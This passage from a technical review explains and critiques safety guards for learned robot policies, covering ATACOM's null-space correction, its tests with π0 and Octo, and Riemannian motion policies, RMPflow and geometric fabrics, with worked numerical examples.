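where $J_g$ is the Jacobian of the limits and $A$ is a diagonal matrix with one $\alpha$ per limit. Side by side, the two matrices form an enlarged Jacobian, $J_u = [J_g \;\; A]$. Its null space contains every permitted combination of joint motion and slack change. The guard computes a matrix $B_u$ whose columns span this null space, and the numbers from the policy determine how far to move along each column. The joint part of the result goes to the robot. In the next cycle, the guard works out the slack afresh from the measured state.

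Many sets of basis vectors span the same null space, and the choice matters if the policy is already trained. Standard matrix routines can return vectors that swap or flip from one cycle to the next, so the same command would produce different motions. Liu and colleagues rotate the vectors in every cycle to align them as closely as possible with the robot's command axes, so the policy's first output still mainly drives the first joint.

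With this choice and a single limit, the effect on the joints is simple. The guard leaves the part of the command that doesn't affect $g$ unchanged and multiplies the rest by

$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{\|J_g\|^2 + \alpha^2}}.$$

This factor is close to one far from the limit, so the guard barely changes the policy's actions. It falls to zero at the limit, where the guard gives the same result as the null-space projector.

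### A wall at three distances

Liu and colleagues considered two forms of $\alpha$, the linear $\beta\mu$ and the exponential $\exp(\beta\mu) - 1$. Tölle and colleagues used the exponential form with $\beta = 10$ for their arm. Suppose a hand moves straight at a wall, so $\|J_g\| = 1$, and the policy keeps commanding 20 centimetres per second.

| Distance to the wall | $\alpha$ | Factor | Actual speed |
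|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 m | 6.39 | 0.99 | 19.8 cm/s |
| 0.05 m | 0.65 | 0.54 | 10.9 cm/s |
| 0.01 m | 0.11 | 0.10 | 2.1 cm/s |

In the last few centimetres, the hand's speed is roughly proportional to the remaining distance, so the gap halves about every third of a second but never fully closes.

On a real arm, the braking also depends on how far the tip moves for a given joint motion. The three-link arm of the previous section had the height Jacobian $[2, 1, 1]$, whose length is about 2.4, and its policy would make the tip fall at 60 centimetres per second. With the tip 5 centimetres above the table, the factor is 0.26 instead of 0.54, so the tip falls at 15 centimetres per second. At 1 centimetre, it falls at 2.6 centimetres per second.

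Extra limits make the guard more cautious even when they describe the same hazard. If a designer represents the approaching hand by four points at the same distance from the wall and writes a limit for each, the factor at 5 centimetres drops from 0.54 to 0.31. The designer can compensate with a larger $\beta$, which leaves more of the policy's commands unchanged but makes the guard brake later and harder. Liu and colleagues warn that a larger $\beta$ requires a faster control loop. With 60 updates a second and a commanded speed of 2 metres per second, for example, a $\beta$ above about 27 would let the hand cross the limit between two updates.

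They tested both forms on a simulated point robot that had to learn to get past a round obstacle, with 25 training runs per setting. The robot never hit the obstacle. Only the linear form with $\beta = 0.3$ failed, because it slowed the robot too much to reach its target in time.

### The three terms of the command

The full formula also has to deal with obstacles that move and with errors that have already happened. Tölle and colleagues write it as

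$$a_{\text{safe}} = a_{\text{drift}}(s) + a_{\text{err}}(s) + B(s)\,a_{\text{policy}}.$$

The last term is the translation described above, where $B$ is the part of $B_u$ that drives the robot. The other two terms are the robot's parts of $-J_u^+\psi$ and $-\lambda J_u^+c$, where $J_u^+$ is the pseudo-inverse of the enlarged Jacobian.

The drift $\psi$ is the rate at which $g$ would rise if the robot received no command. It is zero for a velocity-controlled arm among fixed objects. If the wall moves towards the hand at 10 centimetres per second, the drift term backs the hand away at $10/(1+\alpha^2)$ centimetres per second. That speed is about 0.2 centimetres per second when the wall is 20 centimetres away, 7 when it is 5 centimetres away, and 9.9 when it is 1 centimetre away. When the wall recedes, the formula would make the hand follow it. Liu and colleagues therefore set negative drift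 to zero, as did Tölle and colleagues in their robot experiments.

The error $c$ is $g + \mu$. Inside the limits it is zero, because the guard sets the slack $\mu$ to cancel $g$. Beyond a limit, no permitted slack can cancel $g$, so $c$ becomes positive and the error term drives the robot back at a speed that grows with the depth of the violation. The constant $\lambda$ sets the strength of this correction. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Dynamic High-Dimensional Robotic Tasks* (2022) notes that a controller that runs in discrete time steps needs the error term. A short straight step along the tangent of a curved surface ends slightly off the surface, and without the term these errors would add up.

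Computing the command takes only a matrix decomposition and some multiplications, whereas a filter such as the one in *VLSA* (2025) solves a small optimization problem in every cycle. The formula also returns a command when no permitted one exists. Liu and colleagues consider this an advantage because the command is then the best compromise in the least-squares sense. A guard, however, needs an emergency stop for this case, as the hierarchical program in the previous section does.

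### What the theorems guarantee

Liu and colleagues prove forward invariance for a robot whose motion follows $\dot{s} = f(s) + G(s)a$, with known functions $f$ and $G$ that do not change abruptly. (With a general $G$, the enlarged Jacobian is $[J_gG \;\; A]$.) The proof also assumes that

- the robot's states stay within a bounded region, and at least some of them are safe;
- every $g$ is continuously differentiable;
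- the limits that the robot reaches at the same time respond independently to its commands, so there can't be more of them than there are commands;
- some command within the motors' range keeps the robot on the manifold.

The core of the argument is short. Inserting the formula into the rate of change of $c$ cancels the drift, and $J_uB_u = 0$ removes the policy's command, which leaves

$$\dot{c} = -\lambda c.$$

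If $c$ starts at zero, it stays there whatever the policy outputs. If the robot starts slightly outside its limits, the violation shrinks exponentially. A further proof covers learned policies whose commands jump from one step to the next, provided the robot holds each command for some minimum time.

Recovery works only from states near the safe set. At the exact centre of a round obstacle, for instance, the gradient of $g$ is zero, so the error term gives no direction for correction.

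The independence condition is easy to violate. A gripper that lies flat on a table may touch it at four listed points, but a rigid body's motion can change those four heights in only three independent ways. If the table is fixed, the robot can still satisfy all four limits by staying still, so violating the condition matters more for the proof than in practice.

The theorem on *input-to-state stability* drops the assumption of a perfect model. This property means that a bounded disturbance can cause only a bounded error. Let $\omega$ bound the difference between the robot's actual and predicted velocity, and let $\eta_J$ bound the steepness of the limits. The violation then settles to at most about $\eta_J\omega/\lambda$. For example, if the hand's velocity is off by up to 2 centimetres per second, the steepness is 1 and $\lambda = 10$ per second, the hand can end up 2 millimetres past the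 limit. Because the guarantee allows such violations, the designer should move each limit inwards by the maximum violation.

In this theorem, a disturbance is an error in how the robot moves. An error in the table's assumed position doesn't count, because it puts the manifold itself in the wrong place.

For robots that take acceleration or torque commands, a limit on position alone fails the independence condition, because an acceleration doesn't change the position immediately. Borrowing from control barrier functions, Liu and colleagues replace $g \leq 0$ with $\zeta(g) + \dot{g} \leq 0$, where $\zeta$ is an increasing function that is zero at zero. With $\zeta(g) = 2g$, a hand 5 centimetres from the wall may approach it at no more than 10 centimetres per second.

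### Fast obstacles and weak motors

The assumption about the motors is the hardest to satisfy. Liu and colleagues call it an open problem to construct limits that take the strength of the motors into account, and one of their simulations shows what can go wrong. A point robot, steered by a simple hand-written rule, had to reach a target among ten moving obstacles. They ran 1,000 episodes per setting and counted the share in which the robot arrived in time without a collision. The results for obstacles that moved in circles were:

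| Obstacles' top speed, relative to the robot's | Velocities known exactly | Velocities estimated from noisy positions | Obstacles treated as fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 93% | 55% |
| 100% | 90% | 64% | 34% |
| 150% | 87% | 58% | 24% |

The robot could not always escape obstacles that were faster than it. At equal speeds, it collided when several obstacles closed in and no available motion avoided them all. Knowing the obstacles' velocities made an even bigger difference. The guard considers only the next step, so it can also let the robot move into a gap that is about to close.

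In another simulation, a seven-joint KUKA arm learned to play air hockey under 21 limits, and the researchers gave the guard a wrong value for the arm's top speed. When the value was too high, the guard commanded velocities that the arm could not reach, the low-level controller capped them, and violations became more frequent. With the correct value, 0.1% of training episodes still contained a violation, mainly because the loop ran at only 50 updates a second and the arm did not track its commands perfectly.

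They then moved the game to a real KUKA arm. A policy that scored in 87% of attempts in simulation scored in 12% on the real table. After about 24 hours and 3,000 more attempts on that table, it scored in 71%, and the largest constraint violation in the evaluations stayed close to zero. This is direct evidence that engineers can keep the same guard formula while the policy behind it changes substantially. However, the table and the arm's surroundings were fixed and known.

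### π0 and the hand-drawn boxes

Tölle and colleagues applied ATACOM to large policies. They fine-tuned π0 on demonstrations recorded by remotely controlling a Franka arm. The demonstrations were all safe and were recorded without ATACOM. The policy took instructions such as to grab the pear and put it into the box. It output joint velocities in roughly two-second chunks of 32 steps, and ATACOM updated its correction four times per step.

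The three tasks had different hazards. In the easy task, the robot picked up a plastic fruit and could hit the table. In the medium task, it picked up a tennis ball about 10 centimetres from a large cardboard box. In the hard task, it worked among up to three obstacles.

The researchers represented the arm with imaginary spheres covering its critical parts. With enough spheres, this solves the previous section's problem of the unprotected link. Each sphere had to stay inside the workspace and outside a box around each obstacle. Further limits kept the joints within their range.

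For the evaluation, the researchers drew the boxes themselves to make sure that they were reliable, and left automation to future work. A person therefore also decided what counted as an obstacle. The fruit that the robot is supposed to grasp can't have a box, because the hand could then never close on it. The intended automatic method uses SAM2, a neural network that outlines objects in images, on several camera views. Depth measurements turn the outlines into points in space, and the smallest box around each object's points becomes the obstacle.

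Tölle and colleagues report that all trajectories with the guard were safe. Without it, π0 frequently hit the table in the easy task and often knocked over obstacles in the other two, even when it completed the task. Success rates with and without the guard were similar on average. The guard raised the rate somewhat in the easy task, because a hand that doesn't hit the table lines up better with the fruit. It lowered the rate in the other two, most clearly in the hard one.

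The paper gives these rates only in a bar chart, without the number of trials. That number matters for a claim that nothing went wrong, because twenty runs without a collision, for example, would still be compatible with a true collision rate of up to 14% at 95% confidence.

The completion times are more exact:

| Task | π0 alone | π0 with the guard |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 26 s | 24 s |
| Medium | 23 s | 30 s |
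| Hard | 22 s | 22 s |
| Average | 23 s | 25 s |

The average does not show the slowdown of about 30% next to the cardboard box, where the hand had to work close to a limit. The times also include only successful runs, so they would exclude any run in which the guard held the arm short of its target.

Tölle and colleagues say that their approach gives formal safety guarantees without demonstrations made for that purpose. This is correct under their assumptions, but the theorem applies only to the boxes as drawn. If a box is too small or in the wrong place, the guarantee doesn't cover the object it should enclose, and a box drawn before the run can't follow an object that moves. They name the need for known constraints as the key limitation of their work and say that nobody can list all the constraints in advance for an open-ended task.

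The published distance formula also weakens the guarantee. In the box's own coordinates, with the origin at its centre, a sphere has its centre at $x$ and radius $r$. The formula takes the point on the sphere that faces the centre of the box,

$$x' = \left(1 - \frac{r}{\|x\|}\right)x,$$

and measures how far $x'$ is from the nearest point of the box. But the point that faces the centre isn't always the one closest to the box. Take a box 40 centimetres wide and 20 high, and a sphere with a radius of 5 centimetres that already touches its top, 18 centimetres to the side of the middle. The formula still reports a clearance of 1.8 centimetres. Once $x'$ is inside the box, the distance is zero wherever it is, so the error term doesn't know which way is out. Generous spheres and boxes can hide both problems, and they may well have done so in these tests. An engineer who reuses the formula should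 replace it with the distance from the sphere's centre to the box, minus the radius, and make it negative inside the box.

### Octo on the air hockey table

The second policy was Octo, an open-source general-purpose robot policy. Tölle and colleagues fine-tuned it on 500 simulated air hockey shots from a conventional planner. These shots were safe but did not use ATACOM. The policy output the mallet's sideways and forward velocity 12.5 times a second. Standard kinematics converted this to joint velocities, which the guard corrected 50 times a second. The guard's limits kept the mallet at table height and within the table's edges, the wrist and elbow above the table, and the joints within their range.

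They evaluated every saved stage of fine-tuning over 500 simulated episodes. Octo alone violated the limits heavily at every stage, although its demonstrations were safe. With the guard, it never violated them, which over 500 episodes puts the collision rate below about 0.6% at the same confidence, at least in a simulator where the guard has the correct geometry. Scoring rates were about the same with and without the guard, and both rose during fine-tuning.

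The small drop in performance makes sense for this task. The mallet is always close to its height limits, so the guard allows almost no vertical motion, but the policy only needs to move the mallet across the table. Picking fruit off a table is different because the hand has to move towards the surface that the guard protects.

The researchers also ran Octo on the real table, but only with the guard, because they considered the unguarded policy too dangerous. A motion-capture system tracked the puck, and the simulator turned its measurements into the images that Octo received. The researchers describe the performance as reasonable but give no rate. The test therefore shows that the guard can run on a fast arm, but gives little evidence of how it copes with imperfect vision. Tölle and colleagues presented the work at a workshop of a 2025 robotics conference, and it is best read as an early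 demonstration.

### Moving away from a limit

The factor that slows a robot's hand as it approaches a wall also slows it as it backs away. At a commanded 20 centimetres per second, retreating from 1 centimetre away to 5 centimetres away takes about 0.7 seconds instead of 0.2. This makes the robot clumsy near obstacles and keeps it in a risky place for longer.

*Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Magliano, Liu and colleagues, 2026) removes this drag. For each limit, its guard first calculates whether the policy's command would bring the robot closer to it. If not, the guard ignores that limit for the current cycle, so the hand leaves the wall at full speed.

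They compared the two versions in simulated air hockey and in a task where a drone follows a moving target around a cylinder, with 15 training runs each. The policies were small networks that learned from scratch. They learned faster with the new version in all tasks, and violations were generally fewer or about as frequent, except early in training. The simulated KUKA arm also hit the puck faster, which led to some small violations because the guard's model does not include the motor torques or the low-level controller. As of July 2026, the researchers had not tried the method on a real robot.

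Magliano and colleagues argue that, given a perfect model and perfect constraints, the guarantee still holds because the change affects only commands that are already safe. This also requires that the guard's remaining corrections never turn a command that leads away from a limit into one that leads towards it, which they expect to hold in most cases. It can fail where two surfaces meet at an acute angle. Suppose a robot's hand is touching the underside of a panel that slopes down to a table at 45°. The policy commands 10 centimetres per second towards the corner where they meet and 2 upwards. Because the command leads away from the table, the guard ignores the table's limit. It then removes the part of the command that points into the panel, leaving 4 centimetres per second towards the corner and 4 downwards. The hand now slides down the panel towards the table, whose limit the guard is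 still ignoring. To catch this case, the guard would have to check the ignored limits again after correcting the command.

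## Riemannian motion policies: weighing safety against the task

Null-space projection and ATACOM both give the limits precedence over the policy's command. Riemannian motion policies instead blend task and safety behaviours, as Khatib's potential fields do. Potential fields add the behaviours' contributions directly, but a Riemannian motion policy attaches a matrix of weights to each one, so a behaviour that keeps the hand off a wall can have a large weight perpendicular to the wall and none parallel to it. Safety is still a soft constraint, so whether the hand stays clear of the wall depends on how the safety behaviour's weights compare with the task's.

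### A desired acceleration and its weights

*Riemannian Motion Policies* (Ratliff, Issac and colleagues, 2018) defines a *Riemannian motion policy* (RMP) as a pair $(f, A)$. The function $f$ turns the current position and velocity into a desired acceleration. The *metric* $A$ is a symmetric matrix that sets how much each direction matters, and it can change smoothly with position and velocity. Most RMPs are hand-written formulas with no learned parts, so the word "policy" is a little misleading here.

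The metric puts a price on departures from the desired acceleration. If the robot accelerates at $a$ instead of $f$, the cost is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(f - a)^TA(f - a).$$

Suppose a wall stands to the right of the hand, and the metric is 10 sideways and 0 vertically. Missing the desired acceleration by 1 m/s² sideways then adds a penalty of 5, while missing it vertically adds none.

To combine two RMPs, the controller picks the acceleration with the lowest total cost. Setting the derivative of the cost to zero gives $A_1(f_1 - a) + A_2(f_2 - a) = 0$, and so

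$$(f_1, A_1) + (f_2, A_2) = \big((A_1 + A_2)^+(A_1f_1 + A_2f_2),\; A_1 + A_2\big).$$

This is an average of the two accelerations, weighted by the metrics. The result is also an RMP, so the controller can add more RMPs in any order. Separate programs can therefore compute separate parts of the motion. Ratliff and colleagues suggest that an optimizer could send its RMP about 10 times a second to a loop that contains the obstacle behaviours and runs 1,000 times a second. A learned policy could replace the optimizer.

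### How the weights settle a conflict

The simplest case has one dimension, with positive accelerations pointing towards an obstacle. The task's desired acceleration is +2 m/s² and the obstacle RMP's is −4. If the task has weight 1 and the obstacle RMP has weight $w$, the robot accelerates at

$$a = \frac{2 - 4w}{1 + w}.$$

The table also shows what happens when the task's weight or its desired acceleration changes.

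| Task's desired acceleration | Task weight | Obstacle weight | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 m/s² | 1 | 0.25 | +0.8 m/s² |
| +2 m/s² | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| +2 m/s² | 1 | 10 | −3.5 m/s² |
| +2 m/s² | 40 | 10 | +0.8 m/s² |
| +100 m/s² | 1 | 10 | +5.5 m/s² |

Only the ratio of the weights matters, so an obstacle weight of 10 is no longer safe if the task's weight rises to 40. A large enough command can also drive the robot into the obstacle. If a network malfunctions and outputs 100 m/s², the robot accelerates into the obstacle even though the obstacle's weight is ten times the task's. Under null-space projection, by contrast, a command a hundred times larger left the protected quantity unchanged.

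A negative result doesn't guarantee safety either, because the robot may already be moving. A hand 5 centimetres from the obstacle and approaching at 0.5 metres per second has to brake at 2.5 m/s² or more to stop in time. With the original task and $w = 10$, it stops after 3.6 centimetres. With $w = 1$, the result is −1 m/s², and the hand would need 12.5 centimetres to stop.

A designer can make the outcome predictable by limiting the task's contribution. Suppose the controller caps the policy's desired acceleration at 5 m/s² and fixes its weight at 1. An obstacle weight of 5 then gives the hand at least the 2.5 m/s² of braking it needs, whatever the network outputs. But the calculation has to include every other RMP that acts in the same direction, and it applies only to this speed and distance. A network that outputs commands doesn't normally supply a weight for them, so the engineer has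 to choose one when adding it to the blend.

### From task space to the joints

Engineers write most RMPs in task space, but the robot needs accelerations of its joints. Ratliff and colleagues use the approximation $\ddot{x} \approx J\ddot{q}$, where $J$ is the Jacobian. Putting this into the cost and minimizing it gives the *pullback* of the RMP to configuration space,

$$\big((J^TAJ)^+J^TAf,\; J^TAJ\big).$$

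For the three-link arm of the earlier sections, the height of the tip had the Jacobian $J = [2, 1, 1]$. An RMP that acts on this height with weight $w$ has the pulled-back metric

$$wJ^TJ = w\begin{bmatrix} 4 & 2 & 2 \\ 2 & 1 & 1 \\ 2 & 1 & 1 \end{bmatrix}.$$

The safety behaviour's cost is zero for joint accelerations along $(0, 1, -1)$, which swing the tip sideways without changing its height, so the task alone determines that motion.

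If the learned policy commands joint accelerations of $(-0.3, 0, 0)$ with a weight of 1 on each joint, the tip accelerates downwards at 0.6 m/s² without the height RMP. The height RMP has a desired acceleration of zero, and adding it leaves a fraction $1/(1 + 6w)$ of the downward acceleration. That is 0.09 m/s² at $w = 1$ and 0.01 m/s² at $w = 10$. As $w$ grows, the result approaches that of null-space projection, but the tip still accelerates downwards slightly for any finite $w$. Ratliff and colleagues accordingly describe the metric as a soft alternative to a null space.

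Soft weighting also has an advantage over strict ranking, which can leave a robot without spare joints. *Multi-Objective Policy Generation for Multi-Robot Systems Using Riemannian Motion Policies* (Li, Mukadam and colleagues, 2019) raises this objection to strict ranking for systems with many objectives. A weighted sum always returns a compromise, and a behaviour whose weight is zero does not affect the others. For a guard, however, a compromise between safety and the task can be what the engineer wanted to avoid.

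### The obstacle RMP

Let $d$ be the distance from a point on the robot to an obstacle, and $n$ the unit vector that points from the obstacle to the robot. Ratliff and colleagues give the obstacle RMP the desired acceleration

$$f = \alpha(d)\,n - \beta(d)\,(n^T\dot{x})\,n.$$

The first term pushes the robot away from the obstacle. The second damps its motion, but only along the line to the obstacle, so the hand can slide past a surface without slowing down. The metric is approximately $w(d)\,nn^T$, which has weight only along that line.

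The detailed version in their appendix damps only motion towards the obstacle, in proportion to the square of the approach speed. (The printed formula has the wrong sign and would speed the robot up.) The push decays exponentially with distance, and the weight is

$$w(d) = \left(1 - \frac{d}{r}\right)^2 \quad \text{for } d \leq r,$$

and zero beyond the radius $r$. With a radius of 20 centimetres, the weight is 0.25 at a distance of 10 centimetres, 0.56 at 5 centimetres and 1 at contact. If the accelerations from the one-dimensional example stay constant and the task has weight 1, the two sides balance at 5.9 centimetres.

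The task's weight can change too. Ratliff and colleagues often increase the weight of the RMP that attracts the hand to its target as the hand gets closer, which helps the hand arrive precisely. If the target is right next to an obstacle, the task and obstacle-avoidance weights grow together, so the designer has to check their ratio there as well as in open space.

The metric matters most when there are several obstacles. Suppose a hand is midway between two posts, and the controller pushes it away from each at 4 m/s². If the controller only adds the pushes, they cancel, and a task acceleration of 2 m/s² towards one post goes through unchanged. With RMPs, the pushes still cancel, but their weights add up. If each post has weight 10 and the task has weight 1, the hand accelerates towards the post at only about 0.1 m/s². The posts put no weight on motion through the gap, so they don't slow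 it.

Plain addition also fails when both posts are on the same side, because it doubles the push even though the hand is no closer to anything. An ordinary average avoids the doubling, but with one post nearby and nine far away, it would reduce the push from 4 m/s² to 0.4 m/s². A metric-weighted average gives the distant posts zero weight, so they don't weaken the push.

But because the weights add, the result depends on how many points represent an obstacle. In the one-dimensional example, a single obstacle point with weight 0.25 let the hand accelerate towards the obstacle at 0.8 m/s². If a higher-resolution camera represents the same surface by four neighbouring points, their combined weight is 1 and the hand accelerates away at 1 m/s². An engineer who changes the resolution of the sensors may therefore have to retune the weights.

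### Joint limits as a change of coordinates

Ratliff and colleagues treat joint limits differently. They describe each joint by a new variable $z$, which can take any value, and convert it to the joint angle by

$$q = q_{\min} + \frac{q_{\max} - q_{\min}}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

Every finite $z$ gives an angle inside the limits. When $z$ changes by one unit per second, the Franka arm's first joint turns at 1.2 radians per second in the middle of its range, but at only 0.05 radians per second when it is 0.05 radians from a limit.

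The controller converts the combined RMP to the new variables, adds a spring and damper that pull the arm towards a default posture, and converts the result back. For a single joint, this amounts to another weighted average, in which the spring and damper have weight $\lambda/D^2$, where $\lambda$ is a constant and $D$ is the rate at which $q$ changes with $z$. At 0.05 radians from the limit, this weight is about 560 times as large as in the middle of the range, so the task has almost no influence. In practice, Ratliff and colleagues apply the scaling only to a joint that is close to a limit and moving towards it, so that the joint can move away from the limit freely.

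An exact change of coordinates would make the limits impossible to cross, but the 2018 formulas are not exact. As a joint approaches its limit, $D$ shrinks, which produces a braking acceleration that the approximation $\ddot{x} \approx J\ddot{q}$ leaves out. Only the spring and damper then act to stop the joint, and a fast joint can overshoot its limit.

### The missing term and the choice of coordinates

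The same approximation affects every pullback. The full relation is

$$\ddot{x} = J\ddot{q} + \dot{J}\dot{q},$$

and Ratliff and colleagues drop the last term, on the grounds that it is unnecessary when the control steps are short. But the term itself doesn't shrink with the step. If a hand moves in a straight line at 0.5 metres per second and passes a thin post 10 centimetres away, its distance from the post has an acceleration of 2.5 m/s² at the closest point, although the hand isn't accelerating at all.

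Without this term, the motion depends on the coordinates the engineer uses to describe the robot. For example, an RMP whose desired acceleration is zero moves the hand past the post in a straight line in ordinary coordinates. If the engineer instead uses the hand's distance from the post and its angle around it, and drops the term, the controller keeps the rates of change of both constant. At the hand's closest point, its distance from the post isn't changing, so from there it would circle the post. Ratliff and colleagues present the pullback as independent of the coordinates, but for curved coordinates that independence requires the term they drop.

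*RMPflow* (Cheng, Mukadam and colleagues, 2018), which shares several authors with the earlier paper, restored the term later that year. It proves that the resulting controller doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates, so engineers can move a set of RMPs from one robot to another and keep the same behaviour in task space.

They tested the term on a one-dimensional system with the barrier-like coordinate $x = 1/q$. The motion matched the design with the term and was unstable without it. Stronger damping stabilized the motion without the term, but it still didn't match the design.

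### A tree of task spaces

RMPflow organizes the calculation as a tree. The root is the configuration space, and each leaf is the space of one small task. In the robot experiments, the root branched into a coordinate frame for each link. Control points on the links branched into their distances to each obstacle, and each joint limit had its own leaf.

In each control cycle, a forward pass starts from the joint measurements and calculates the position and velocity in every space down to the leaves. Each leaf then evaluates its own formula. A backward pass collects the results, using the force $F = Ma$ in place of the desired acceleration $a$, where $M$ is the weight matrix. A parent with several children receives

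$$F = \sum_i J_i^T(F_i - M_i\dot{J}_i\dot{x}), \qquad M = \sum_i J_i^TM_iJ_i.$$

At the root, the controller calculates the joint accelerations $M^+F$. This step requires the only matrix inversion in the cycle, and the total computation grows in proportion to the number of tasks.

The weights in RMPflow can depend on velocity as well as position. For an obstacle, Cheng and colleagues compute the weight by multiplying two factors. The first grows as the robot gets closer, and the second grows with the approach speed and falls to zero when the robot moves away, so an obstacle behind the hand doesn't slow it down. Magliano and colleagues later gave ATACOM a similar property.

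### The energy function and the stability theorem

Cheng and colleagues prove stability for leaves that behave like a mass moving through a landscape with friction. They call these *geometric dynamical systems*, and each one follows

$$(G + \Xi)\,\ddot{x} + \xi = -\nabla\Phi - B\dot{x}.$$

The metric $G$ acts as the mass, the potential $\Phi$ as the height of the landscape, and $B$ as the friction. Because this mass can vary with position and velocity, the equation needs two correction terms, $\Xi$ and $\xi$. The weight matrix in the tree is $M = G + \Xi$.

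Combining leaves of this kind through the tree gives a root of essentially the same kind, whose potential is the sum of theirs. Its energy is

$$V = \tfrac{1}{2}\dot{q}^TG\dot{q} + \Phi(q),$$

and along any motion of the robot

$$\dot{V} = -\dot{q}^TB\dot{q}.$$

The energy can never rise, and with friction in every direction it keeps falling as long as the robot moves. By the theorem, the robot approaches a state of rest where the potential is flat, provided that every leaf is a geometric dynamical system and that $G$ and $B$ at the root are positive definite, meaning that every joint motion has some mass and some friction. A designer can meet the friction condition by adding a leaf that lightly damps all the joints. For a metric that depends on speed, such as the one for obstacles, it is also enough that the metric never decreases as the robot moves faster in either direction.

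The correction terms improve motion near obstacles. In one simulation, a particle moved past a round obstacle that had no repulsive potential, only a metric that grew with the inverse fourth power of the distance. The particle curved around the obstacle with the corrections, but moved in a straight line at constant speed without them. When Cheng and colleagues added a goal and left out the corrections, the path oscillated near the obstacle, which can appear as jitter on a real arm.

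### Why a stable robot can still collide

The theorem describes where the robot comes to rest and doesn't rule out a collision on the way. It does contain the words "forward invariant set", but that set consists of the resting states and not of the safe ones. (A resting state can also lie short of the goal, like the local minima of potential fields.)

Since $V$ never rises, the robot can't reach any position where the potential is higher than its initial energy, so it can't collide with an obstacle whose potential at contact exceeds that energy. Suppose a hand with weight 1 approaches an obstacle whose potential rises from 0 to 0.8 at contact. At 1 metre per second, the hand's energy is 0.5, so it stops in time. At 1.5 metres per second, its energy is 1.1 and it can hit the obstacle, unless friction slows it down enough first. If the potential grows without bound as the hand nears the obstacle,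 the hand can't hit it at any initial speed. One simulation by Cheng and colleagues used the potential $0.0005/d^8$. With a total energy of 1 and no negative potentials elsewhere, the particle could never come closer than 0.39 in the units of that example.

An unbounded metric can also keep the robot away from an obstacle, if it grows fast enough. If $g$ is the metric for the distance $d$, then $\tfrac{1}{2}g\dot{d}^2$ can't exceed the energy above the lowest potential, which limits the approach speed. When $g$ grows like $1/d^2$, the speed limit is proportional to the distance and the hand never reaches the obstacle, much as with ATACOM. When $g$ grows only like $1/d$, the hand slows down but still touches the obstacle in finite time. For robot arms, Cheng and colleagues suggest a distance weight of $(r - d)^2/d$, which grows like $1/d$, so the designer also needs a potential that grows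 without bound.

The controllers in the main experiments had no such unbounded weights. In the version by Ratliff and colleagues, both the push and the weight are finite at contact. Cheng and colleagues capped the obstacle weight in their reaching trials. Those trials had no collisions, but because the weight was capped, the theorem doesn't guarantee the same result at other speeds or in other scenes.

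### Adding a learned command

A learned command is generally not the slope of a potential plus friction, so the theorem doesn't cover a tree that contains one. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that some useful RMPs, such as those derived from motion optimizers, may fall outside their class.

A learned policy can add enough energy to push the hand over the barrier around an obstacle. A hand that starts at 1 m/s has an energy of 0.5, too little to cross a barrier of 0.8. If the policy commands 2 m/s² towards the obstacle over half a metre, with weight 1, it adds 1.0 to the energy. Ignoring friction, the hand then has an energy of 1.5 and hits the obstacle. The stability proof also fails, because a policy that keeps adding energy can keep the arm moving forever.

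An unbounded barrier gives better protection. If the learned command is bounded and has a constant weight in configuration space, the energy stays finite for any finite time, so in an ideal model the hand still can't touch the obstacle. On a real robot, limited motor forces and finite control steps can let the hand through the barrier. Engineers who want to attach a learned policy therefore have reason to look at two later designs: geometric fabrics, which are built to be driven by an outside input, and SafePBDS, which adds hard constraints.

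### The experiments of 2018

Ratliff and colleagues tested whether the directional information in the metrics matters. They simulated a seven-joint arm that had to reach past four cylinders to targets on the other side, in three arrangements. Up to 150 controllers acted on the seven joints at once. For comparison, they replaced every pulled-back metric with one that was equal in all directions and scaled to match the largest weight of the original. This scaling worked best of the several they tried.

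With the original metrics, the arm completed all the reaching tasks. With uniform metrics, the controllers interfered with each other and overpowered the ones meant to stabilize the arm. Giving the stabilizing controllers more weight made the arm steadier but less able to reach its targets, and at every setting it occasionally hit an obstacle. The paper shows these collisions in a video but doesn't count them.

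A second experiment tested a simple rule for pulling the arm back from among obstacles into a folded posture, while the obstacle RMPs kept it clear of them. The researchers placed the arm by hand in 20 starting positions, such as reaching between two cylinders. The simplest version of the rule drew each joint towards its folded angle and succeeded from 18 of them. A version that also drew the wrist towards the forearm succeeded from all 20. An arm that can always fold up and stretch out again can cross a cluttered scene without a planner, as long as nothing blocks its elbow.

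Cheng and colleagues ran a larger comparison with a simulated ABB YuMi arm, using six cluttered scenes and the same 20 targets in each. RMPflow never collided in these 120 trials. If the trials were independent, the collision rate would be below about 2.5% at 95% confidence, but they shared scenes and targets, so the evidence is somewhat weaker.

The alternatives to RMPflow were potential-field controllers whose weights were the same in every direction. At low weights, the arm sometimes got closer to its target than with RMPflow, but only because it pushed straight through obstacles. Multiplying the obstacle weights by up to ten reduced collisions but didn't eliminate them, and the arm became slower and stopped further from its targets. Letting the weights grow near obstacles, but still equally in all directions, made little difference. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the direction of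 the weights is the decisive factor. This is plausible, but the alternatives also lacked the correction terms and measured obstacles in a different task space, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of direction.

None of these comparisons included a learned policy. The task was an attraction towards a target, and its designers chose the strength and weight of both the attraction and the obstacle RMPs. The comparisons are good evidence that one team can balance many hand-written behaviours, but they don't test a task command that nobody has tuned.

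Cheng and colleagues also ran the system on two real two-armed robots, a YuMi and a Baxter, which picked up objects in clutter and put things into a drawer while cameras tracked the scene. This early version left out the correction terms and used extra damping and lower speeds to stay stable. They report that it worked well for these tasks, but they expect the behaviour to differ more between robots at higher speeds.

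## Learned policies that act through RMPs and geometric fabrics

The RMPflow theorem doesn't cover a tree of RMPs that contains a learned command, because the neural network producing the command can keep adding energy. Several of the same researchers later developed *geometric fabrics*, which are designed to accept outside commands. A fabric is a motion system that would move at constant energy if nothing pushed it. A goal or a neural network pushes the system, and the fabric bends the resulting path around obstacles and joint limits.

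### Avoidance that disappears at rest

An obstacle RMP pushes on a hand even when the hand isn't moving. If the target is close to a wall, the push and the attraction can balance before the hand gets there, as they do in a potential field. Van Wyk, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Geometric Fabrics*, replace most of this push with an acceleration $h$ that depends on velocity in a particular way:

$$h(q, \lambda\dot{q}) = \lambda^2\,h(q, \dot{q}) \quad \text{for } \lambda \geq 0.$$

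With $\lambda = 0$ the acceleration is zero, so it can't hold a resting hand away from its target. *Geometric Fabrics for the Acceleration-based Design of Robotic Motion* (Xie, Van Wyk and colleagues, 2020) calls fabrics *unbiased* for this reason.

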